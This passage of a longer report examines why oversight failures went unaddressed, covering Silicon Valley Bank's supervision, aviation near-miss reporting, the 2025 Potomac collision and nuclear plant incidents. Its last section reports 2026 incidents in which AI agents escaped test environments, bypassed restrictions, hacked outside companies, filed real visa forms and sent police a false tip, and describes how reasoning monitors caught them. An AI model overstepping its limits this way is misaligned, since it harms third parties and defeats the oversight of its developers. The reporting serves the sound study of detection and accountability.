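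A bank can survive such losses if its depositors stay. But about 94 percent of this bank's deposits were uninsured, and its customers knew one another. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Depositors tried to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A finding is a formal notice that a bank must fix a problem.

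| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank was poorly prepared for large withdrawals | Issued six findings, but kept a satisfactory rating |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three findings |
| From July 2022 | It repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals | Treated this as an operational problem |
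| August 2022 | Its management was unsatisfactory | Lowered its ratings for the first time since at least 2017 and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Its models of interest rate risk were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had moved out $49 billion that year | Wrote a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | Rising rates had left it with serious risks | Briefed the Fed's governors |

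The enforcement agreement was still a draft when the bank failed, more than seven months after supervisors began work on it.

The Fed detected some of the danger at Silicon Valley Bank early. According to its inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), analysts at headquarters identified rising interest rates as a risk in late 2020 and had the bank's parent company on their watch list by June 2022. Before 2008, regulators rarely had such a specific warning about a large bank. But to judge how good the warning was, we would need to know how many other banks on the list survived.

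The examiners responsible for the bank were slower to recognize the danger. They rated its ability to meet withdrawals "strong" from 2017 to 2021. One of their standard measures counted its deposits as stable because it excluded only certain types of deposit and didn't account for how many were uninsured. According to the inspector general, supervisors also seemed to assume that the bank's customers were loyal.

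Only one of the 31 findings listed by the Federal Reserve was directly about interest rates. Thirteen were about computer systems, data or access to them, and six were about preparing for withdrawals. The examiners had proposed a thorough review of interest rate risk but postponed it to deal with problems in management and auditing. They eventually scheduled it for May 2023, but the bank failed in March.

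### Why nobody forced the bank to change

The Fed supervised banks with less than $100 billion of assets through a lighter program with fewer staff. As Silicon Valley Bank grew between 2017 and 2020, the hours supervisors scheduled for it fell by more than 40 percent, partly because of the pandemic. When the bank passed $100 billion in 2021, the Fed had to build a new team. That team found serious weaknesses within months and considered lowering the rating of the bank's management. But the previous team had just rated the bank satisfactory, and officials decided they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse the rating.

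Fed staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing them. No written policy required this. In 2021 staff warned the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers at the time would not support it. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers had similarly wanted engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe.

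Responsibility was also unclear. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Fed's headquarters before changing a rating. The same staff graded San Francisco's work, which gave supervisors there a reason not to disagree with them. In 2022, the headquarters staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "strong" and praised the team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank for its "superior ability."

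Congress had tried to prevent this kind of delay. Dodd-Frank required the Fed to write a rule for intervening early at troubled institutions, to take effect in January 2012. The Fed had still not completed it when GAO published *Bank Supervision* (2024), though Fed officials said other rules served much of the same purpose. An older law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. GAO recommended in 2011 that they also consider warning signs other than capital. They considered such signs but did not add them, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital looked healthy almost to the end, so the existing triggers did not force regulators to act.

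The stress tests did not help either. Under the Fed's phase-in rules, the bank would not have taken its first one until 2024. Even an earlier test would probably have missed the main danger, because the scenarios used in those years had low or falling interest rates. The test also measures capital losses over two years, not whether a bank could pay out a quarter of its deposits in one day.

### Did the 2018 rollback matter?

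Dodd-Frank originally applied its stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. Banks lobbied for years to raise that threshold. Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, told the Senate in 2015 that his bank did not pose a risk to the whole system. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, with bipartisan support, and let the Fed decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed gave many of them lighter requirements. It also raised its own threshold for closer supervision to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

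The Fed's review estimated that under the old rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it was required to hold in December 2022, and 17 percent short in February 2023. It would also have had to report $1.9 billion less capital. These shortfalls would have forced the bank to act sooner and might also have alerted investors.

Defenders of the rollback reply that $50 billion was an arbitrary line and that strict rules raise the cost of lending at banks whose failure would not endanger the country. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, agreed that the line was too low, though by 2018 he was on the board of a bank that benefited from the change. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* blames inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases rather than the 2018 law. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which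 represents large banks, argued in *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023) that examiners had behaved like management consultants. He said they already had enough power and needed to use it on the basic risks to a bank's finances.

Newell's criticism fits the findings well. But the old rules would not have made the bank subtract most of its bond losses from its capital, and it could have met the requirement for easily sold assets partly with more government bonds. So the looser rules may not have decided whether the bank survived. The claim that the rollback delayed detection is easier to defend, because under the old rules closer supervision would have started years earlier, while the bank was still much smaller. The Fed's reviewers said the broader change in culture was difficult to judge.

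The industry also resisted new rules after the failure. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, including in television advertisements, and regulators never adopted it in its original form. In September 2024 the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, offered a much weaker version.

### The reforms in 2025 and 2026

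The Office of Financial Research has lost most of its staff. Its budget plan shows full-time positions falling from 189 in 2025 to 72 in 2026. The office also closed a computing platform it had built so that the Council's members could analyze data together. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that congressional Republicans tried to eliminate the office in 2025 because they thought its work duplicated the Council's. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that they could not do so in a budget bill. More than 50 former officials and academics defended the office, saying it filled important gaps in research. PYMNTS describes a round of 40 layoffs in 2018, which the Biden administration later reversed.

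The office has just begun to collect the repo data it lacked in 2020, but it now has far fewer people to study them for signs of trouble. Its published performance measures would not show if this weakened its ability to find risks, because they track only how often it updates its monitoring tools and how quickly it answers the Council.

The Council still meets. Treasury's account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), describes the financial system as resilient and reports that the Council approved a $9.3 million budget. Members also discussed fraud against households and efforts to simplify bank regulation.

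Stress tests continue too, but the Fed is making them more predictable. In February testimony, the Federal Reserve (2026) described a proposal to publish its models and let the public comment on its scenarios. Banks have long complained that secret models produce erratic capital requirements, and outside experts may find mistakes in the models once they are published. But a bank that knows the models can move its risks to where the test is least sensitive, which would make the results less informative.

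The largest changes are in day-to-day supervision. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's head of supervision in 2025, wants examiners to concentrate on risks that could make a bank fail. *Regulatory Realignment* (JD Supra, 2026) describes her review of open findings, which would downgrade minor ones to nonbinding observations. The OCC and FDIC adopted similar limits in August, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed will also divide supervision into five regions, each with one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

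Bowman's case rests partly on a new review of Silicon Valley Bank she commissioned from the consulting company Starling. The review's first findings, released in September, attribute the bank's failure to a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the Fed's supervisors rather than to deregulation or social media, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Campbell (2026) points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that these findings mainly reassess three earlier government reviews. Some observers had questioned the new review's neutrality in June, as he reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026).

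The Fed's 2023 review deserves some of the same suspicion, because Barr, who favored stricter rules, oversaw it, and it partly blamed looser rules. The review commissioned by Bowman, who favors lighter rules, does not blame deregulation. The most reliable conclusion is the one both reviews reached, that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses and took too long to act.

A single leader for each region could reduce the time spent seeking agreement, which delayed action in 2022. Fewer findings about paperwork could also give examiners more time to review a bank's finances. The raw count of findings can mislead because examiners sometimes took several months to update their records after a bank had fixed a problem, according to *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* (Campbell, 2026).

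But it is hard to tell in advance which procedural faults are dangerous. In the six findings of November 2021, examiners criticized how Silicon Valley Bank designed its internal tests, classified its deposits and planned for emergencies. An examiner under pressure to ignore procedural faults might have left these findings out, although they concerned the weakness that destroyed the bank 16 months later. Higher size thresholds could also recreate the delay of 2018 to 2021, when the Fed supervised a fast-growing bank under a program meant for smaller ones.

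## Which reforms did improve detection, and did the gains last?

The case that reforms improved detection is strongest for commercial aviation and nuclear power. After accidents in the 1970s, both industries set up permanent systems for studying small failures, and several still operate. These systems made it much easier to collect warnings and pass them to people who could understand them, but did less to ensure that anyone acted on them. Serious dangers still went uncorrected at a reactor in Ohio in 2002 and over Washington, D.C., in 2025.

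### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, in bad weather. When a controller cleared the crew for the approach, they took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The controller had left the crew responsible for staying above the hills. The plane hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

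A United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to a NASA presentation (2021), the pilots told their company, but United had no way to share the warning with other airlines. United had recognized the problem, but the crew who needed the warning never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a confidential reporting program in May 1975. But a pilot who reported a mistake to the FAA would be confessing to the agency that could suspend his license, so that August the FAA agreed that NASA would run the program. NASA employed researchers who studied human error in the cockpit, and it had no power to punish pilots. The program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began work on April 15, 1976, and the FAA still pays for it. *CALLBACK*, the NASA newsletter for the system, lists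 the system's four principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

The FAA resisted giving up its power to punish. An article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a "significant bureaucratic battle" over how much immunity to offer. It also quotes Linda Connell, a longtime director of the reporting system, who thinks pilots came to trust the system partly because the rules named NASA, rather than an unspecified third party, as the recipient of their reports.

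The immunity has limits. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

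Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart, descends too early and sees the ground just in time. The pilot sends NASA a report form with his or her name on a detachable strip. An analyst, usually a retired pilot or controller, reads the report and may telephone with questions. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it as proof of the date, removes identifying details from the report and adds it to a searchable public database. If the danger looks urgent, NASA also alerts whoever can correct the chart, such as an FAA office or the company that publishes it. NASA can't order a correction, so the recipient decides whether to make one.

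### Did the reports make flying safer?

The US aviation reporting system clearly improved the collection of safety reports. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper on the program's first decades, says annual reports grew from about 3,000 to 32,000, most of them from pilots. When the FAA narrowed the immunity for people who filed reports in 1979, pilots' groups predicted that people would stop reporting. The later growth suggests that partial immunity was enough to keep them reporting.

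More reports don't prove that flying became safer, and the reports are not a fair sample. A pilot who fears punishment for flying at the wrong altitude has a much stronger reason to file a report than one who notices a badly lit taxiway. Confidentiality also limits follow-up, because nobody can ask the pilot for more information once NASA has removed the name.

Flying did become much safer. Between 2009 and the end of 2024, no accident aboard a US airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so luck can't explain this record, as it could the shuttle's 87 safe missions. But reporting was only one of many changes. Within weeks of the TWA crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and these probably did more than any reporting system to prevent crashes of that kind. Better engines,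 simulators and collision alarms also helped.

The best evidence for the reporting system is more modest: pilots who made the United crew's mistake today could warn every airline through NASA with little risk to their careers. The system has improved detection, though nobody can say how many lives it has saved.

### The close encounters over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US aviation accidents, found that the danger had been visible in official data for years.

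The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the east bank of the Potomac that ran beneath the approach to runway 33. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy testified in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that a helicopter at the route's top altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the planes and avoid them.

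The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he could see the jet. The NTSB thinks he had probably got into the habit of answering before he had found the aircraft, because this kept traffic moving and nothing had gone wrong. The agency cited the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan had described at NASA. The controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but one of them pressed a microphone button at that moment and blocked part of the message.

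Several systems had recorded planes and helicopters passing close to each other near the airport. The figures below come from Homendy's testimony and cover different periods between 2018 and 2025.

| Source | What it recorded | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | About 18 close calls a year | Airlines and the FAA read them but did not identify the danger |
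| Cockpit collision alarms | About 15 orders to climb or descend a month | Nobody routinely monitored the data from ground receivers |
| Automatic FAA risk system | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Reviewers looked mainly for broken rules |
| Radar tracks on two helicopter routes | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |

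The problem may have been getting worse. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counted 99 encounters within 500 feet on the same routes in 2024, or about eight a month, though it may have counted them differently.

Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport for review. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Under visual separation, two aircraft could pass very close without breaking a rule, so a reviewer looking for violations might see nothing wrong.

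After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers in the airport tower formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused because its chart standards reserved "hotspots" for places where aircraft move on the ground. In July 2015, NASA's reporting system received an account of a near miss between a helicopter and a plane circling to runway 33, the same maneuver that the American jet was making in 2025.

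The helicopter operators knew much less. Collision alarms sounded in the airliners, but most helicopters had none, and the FAA had no established process for telling helicopter pilots or operators afterwards. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its helicopters were setting off the alarms. The Army did not collect flight data that would have shown its pilots how often they flew too high. Price (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

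The FAA could have studied the closest of these encounters first. According to The Daily Beast, Homendy counted 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, or about one for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. The FAA's best defense is that nearly all were harmless, and no office could thoroughly investigate 390 a month. But the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in only 85 cases, about two a month. The NTSB's map of the radar data showed several clusters of close encounters, including one at the collision site, so this analysis would at least have put Route 4 on a short list.

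False alarms were a problem in the tower too. Controllers called their computer's collision alerts "pretty common," and the NTSB cited estimates that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision, the alarm was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. He was still listening, since he responded to the final alert within about six seconds, but the alert looked the same whether the danger was slight or extreme.

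In March 2025, the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts, almost twelve years after the near miss that prompted the controllers' first proposal. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. They include a public database of close encounters and a process for promptly telling everyone involved.

### Three Mile Island and the reactor owners

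The nuclear industry had missed a similar warning. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Nearly the same sequence had begun in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, but operators there closed off the leak in time.

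The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, knew about the event at Davis-Besse. But its analysis was incomplete and nobody passed the lessons to Three Mile Island, according to *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* (Callan, 1998). The government had created an office to study operating reports in 1972 but dismantled it in a 1975 reorganization. In 1978, GAO found that the NRC had no systematic program for learning from such events. The commissioners asked for a briefing on this in February 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident happened before their staff could give it.

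Reactor owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year because they feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea. INPO distributes reports of equipment failures and mistakes, so a company doesn't have to discover every problem for itself.

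About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, inspects equipment and rates the plant. An experienced operator from another reactor may notice bad habits that a government inspector with a checklist would miss. INPO keeps its ratings confidential but tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

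Embarrassment among executives did not always work quickly. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors about its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO had detected the problem early but had much more influence after the regulator closed the plant.

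US reactors ran much more smoothly in the following decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but so did new NRC rules, better training and the companies' own interest in selling more electricity. It is hard for outsiders to judge INPO's effect because of the secrecy that makes managers candid with it.

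### Measuring how close an event came to disaster

The NRC created its own Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data in 1979 to look for patterns in reports from plants. The office was separate from the staff who licensed and inspected reactors. The commissioners knew that the office would duplicate some of that staff's work and thought the duplication necessary.

In the same year, the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which estimates how close an event came to damaging a reactor's core. Analysts take what went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

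For example, suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and the plant needs power to cool its core. It has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 20 chance of failing to start. If neither starts, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the staff won't restore power in time. With both generators available, the chance of core damage is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

If one generator was already out of service for repairs when the storm came, the chance is

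0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

In both cases the lights may flicker and nobody gets hurt, but the second storm was twenty times more dangerous.

Sometimes equipment is broken for a while but nothing happens that requires it. Analysts then calculate the added risk:

added risk = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted.

If a broken pump raises the yearly chance of core damage from 2 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000 and stays broken for three months, the added risk is 0.00008 × 0.25, or 1 in 50,000.

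The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as significant if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2024 the program received 165 event reports, screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24 (Hunter 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). In October of that year, a relief valve failed to open at the South Texas Project plant, an event that scored about three in a million. This ranking lets a small staff concentrate on the worst cases, which the FAA's reviewers had no good way to do.

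The calculation's accuracy depends on the model. For example, if contaminated fuel could stop both generators, multiplying their separate chances of failure makes the plant look much safer than it is. The program also depends on somebody finding and reporting the fault, so it helps more with judging the importance of known problems than with discovering unknown ones.

### Closing the office

By 1998 the NRC's managers thought they no longer needed a separate office for operating data. Callan, the agency's senior staff official, argued that reporting rules had improved, inspectors paid more attention to events, and the industry now had its own strong analysis from INPO. He proposed moving most of the NRC's analysis of operating data to its research office, with 30 staff at first and 24 a year later, and expected to need about ten fewer full-time positions.

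The commissioners agreed that December. In *Staff Requirements*, the memo recording their decision, Hoyle (1998) told the staff to keep the work "independent of licensing functions." The office closed in 1999.

A few years later, an NRC task force found that much of the work had lapsed. According to its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the agency generally no longer reviewed long-term trends in failures. The NRC's manual still assigned reviews to the office that had closed. The research office studied operating data, but usually only when the office responsible for licensing reactors asked it to. This met the commissioners' condition in name only, because analysts who wait for a request can't easily raise a problem that the licensing staff have overlooked.

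### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked tube that passed through the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. Beside it they found a hole about the size of a pineapple. Acidic cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. The NRC's precursor analysts later estimated the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

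The plant's operators had plenty of warning about the leak. Rust-colored deposits lay on the lid. From 1998 to 2002, the air monitors meant to detect leaks stopped working hundreds of times, often because acid and rust had clogged their filters. In effect, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, treated the clogging as a fault in the monitors instead of a sign of a leak. The staff changed the filters, moved the points where the monitors sampled air, and installed large air cleaners inside the building. In 1999 the company asked for looser rules on how many leak detectors had to work, and the NRC agreed.

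NRC inspectors at the plant also saw some of these signs but did not realize how serious they were, so they did not fully report them. GAO found that the NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a "good performer" and so did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

The NRC had known about the general danger for much longer. Engineers found cracks in similar tubes at a French reactor in 1991. In 1993 the NRC accepted the US industry's argument that plant staff would spot any leak before it did much damage, but it never checked whether their inspections were good enough. Tests in the 1990s showed that leaking acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year. Some people at the NRC knew this, but most did not.

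After worse cracks appeared at another plant in 2001, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling, in spring 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then compromised and let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the agency had no guidance for such a decision and that its risk estimate, though too low, still exceeded the level it normally accepted. In 2006 the company that ran the plant admitted that its employees had also given the NRC false information, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

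Closing the data office removed one chance for the NRC to notice the pattern of leaks and corrosion, though there is no good way to tell whether the office would have noticed it. Spreading warnings about such problems was the kind of work the office had existed to do, and the task force listed failure to learn from operating experience first among its reasons why nobody prevented the damage. But the office was open in 1993, when the NRC accepted the industry's reassurance, and still open when the plant's monitors began to clog. It also would not have seen evidence that the company concealed.

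The NRC responded with stricter inspections of reactor lids and better training for its inspectors. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. GAO thought in 2004 that the same kind of corrosion was unlikely to recur soon, but that the NRC was still poor at noticing when a plant's safety was starting to decline. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation that it develop better ways to detect such declines.

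### What the successful reforms had in common

Both industries have frequent small failures to study, such as misread charts and broken pumps, while an intelligence agency may have only a handful of serious plots to learn from. But people can get used to frequent warnings. Close encounters between helicopters and airliners came to seem normal, as did clogged filters at Davis-Besse. Small events are most useful when analysts rank them by how badly they could have ended. The NRC has done this since 1979, but before the Washington collision the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter.

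People also need protection when they report their own mistakes. This has worked in NASA's system, but it wasn't enough in the Army. The NTSB found that pilots in the helicopter's unit felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet those in its brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. They did not explain why. Research on other pilots suggests that people don't report problems when it takes effort and they doubt anything will change. Protection was also uneven within the FAA. Controllers at Reagan National filed 520 confidential reports between 2011 and 2023, but one FAA safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

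An analyst who doesn't run the operation is more likely to question it. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, and the people who reviewed its automatic warnings worked for the air traffic organization. This supports the case for independence, but a separate FAA office had overseen that organization since 2004 and did not get the route changed. The NRC's data office was independent too, and the agency still accepted the industry's assumptions about leaks. Independent analysts also need complete data, the freedom to choose what they study, and access to someone who can order a repair.

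The weakest part of both systems was the duty to act, because NASA and the NTSB can only advise. A legal duty would help, but it can also fail. FAA rules already required a yearly review of helicopter routes, yet the agency could not produce any record of reviewing those around Washington. The NRC had the power to close Davis-Besse but negotiated instead. A duty to act is more likely to work if it comes with a deadline, a named official and a published reason for any refusal, none of which the tower controllers who wanted to move Route 4 had.

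Companies that suffer from one another's failures have an incentive to monitor one another. INPO depends on this incentive, but banks had it too before 2008 and did not monitor one another. Banks competed and hid their positions, whereas most reactor owners in 1979 had local monopolies and lost little by sharing technical secrets. Shared interests can also lead companies to make the same convenient mistake. The owners of reactors like Davis-Besse jointly told the NRC that plant staff would find leaks in time. Nobody wanted the expensive inspections that would have shown this was wrong, and the owners' association did not check whether its members were following its advice.

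These conditions help explain why detection improved, but they explain less about why some reforms outlasted others. NASA's reporting system has probably survived partly because pilots benefit from it personally. When the FAA narrowed their immunity in 1979, they organized to defend it. The NRC's data office helped the public by preventing accidents that nobody would hear about, so few people had a personal reason to defend it when managers looked for savings. The NRC's precursor program has survived without a group like the pilots behind it, and the agency released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June. The program is small and produces a number every year, which may make it easier to justify than an office whose job was to notice what everyone else had missed.

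## How have institutions responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Over the next few months, OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes, President Trump created a task force, and federal agencies wrote guidance for AI companies. Almost everything the US government has asked of the companies is voluntary.

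### Who noticed, and when?

OpenAI had warnings for about eight weeks before it understood what its agents were doing. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response. The dates below also draw on The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

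| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw test agents reach the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff on call let the test continue |
| July 5 | The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | Security staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
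| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A second monitoring alert | Investigated and began stopping the tests |

On July 20 OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, and the next day it told Hugging Face and the public.

People at OpenAI saw each of the early signals, but nobody put them together. The security staff who rebuilt the service in July fixed the faults they could see without realizing that agents had been getting around their restrictions since May. Similarly, the FBI and the Army had each held part of the evidence in the Fort Hood case.

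OpenAI also failed to collect some of the best evidence because it didn't run its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI was already using them on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, and the estimate doesn't account for false alarms. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on call in June did not.

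After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and hacked outside organizations. Meta disclosed a case of its own on August 6. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

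Anthropic's first review did not find every incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more that the company disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic was already looking for cases of this kind when the August applications were submitted. In the other incident, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. These cases may have taken longer to find because filling in a web form doesn't look like hacking.

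Australia waited longer than any other victim to be told of a breach. In June an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September from an email to a general public inbox, about a month after OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

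| Incident | Who found it | Time to find it | Time to tell those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Roughly two months | About a month |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | One day |
| Philadelphia police tip, July | Anthropic | About two months | Two weeks at most |

In all three cases, the developer took longer to find the incident than to tell the people affected. Legal reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a stricter deadline would not have shortened the longest delays. The figures leave out any incidents that nobody has found yet.

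### Why did July's event get a response?

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Digital Spirits, lists several earlier serious AI incidents that had little effect on policy. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment and, without instruction, posted on public web pages. On July 1, the security company Sysdig described what it thought was the first ransomware attacker automated from start to finish.

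The July incident may have drawn attention partly because it made a good story and partly because of who told it, according to the essay. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and stressed its importance. By contrast, Anthropic had mentioned the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page technical document, and the details of the Mexican attacks came from lesser-known security companies.

The first case on the list fits this explanation poorly. Anthropic published a dedicated report on the Chinese hackers and got front-page coverage, yet the main response in Washington was one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Differences between the events themselves may explain more. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, people had decided to attack the targets, so officials could treat the attacks as ordinary crime or espionage with better tools. Mythos acted without instructions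 but harmed nobody outside Anthropic, and people tend to find such near misses reassuring. The July attack had a named victim, and nobody had ordered the agent to carry it out.

That victim also announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so the two companies could not have settled the matter privately. This makes the intrusion close to what Birkland calls a focusing event. Anthropic and Meta's disclosures soon afterwards made it harder to dismiss OpenAI's case as one company's mistake. But this reasoning is after the fact and rests on half a dozen events, so it can't show which difference mattered most.

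### Who investigated?

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on August 26, after consulting outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. But Forlini points out that the report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account, published on July 29, contains much more direct evidence.

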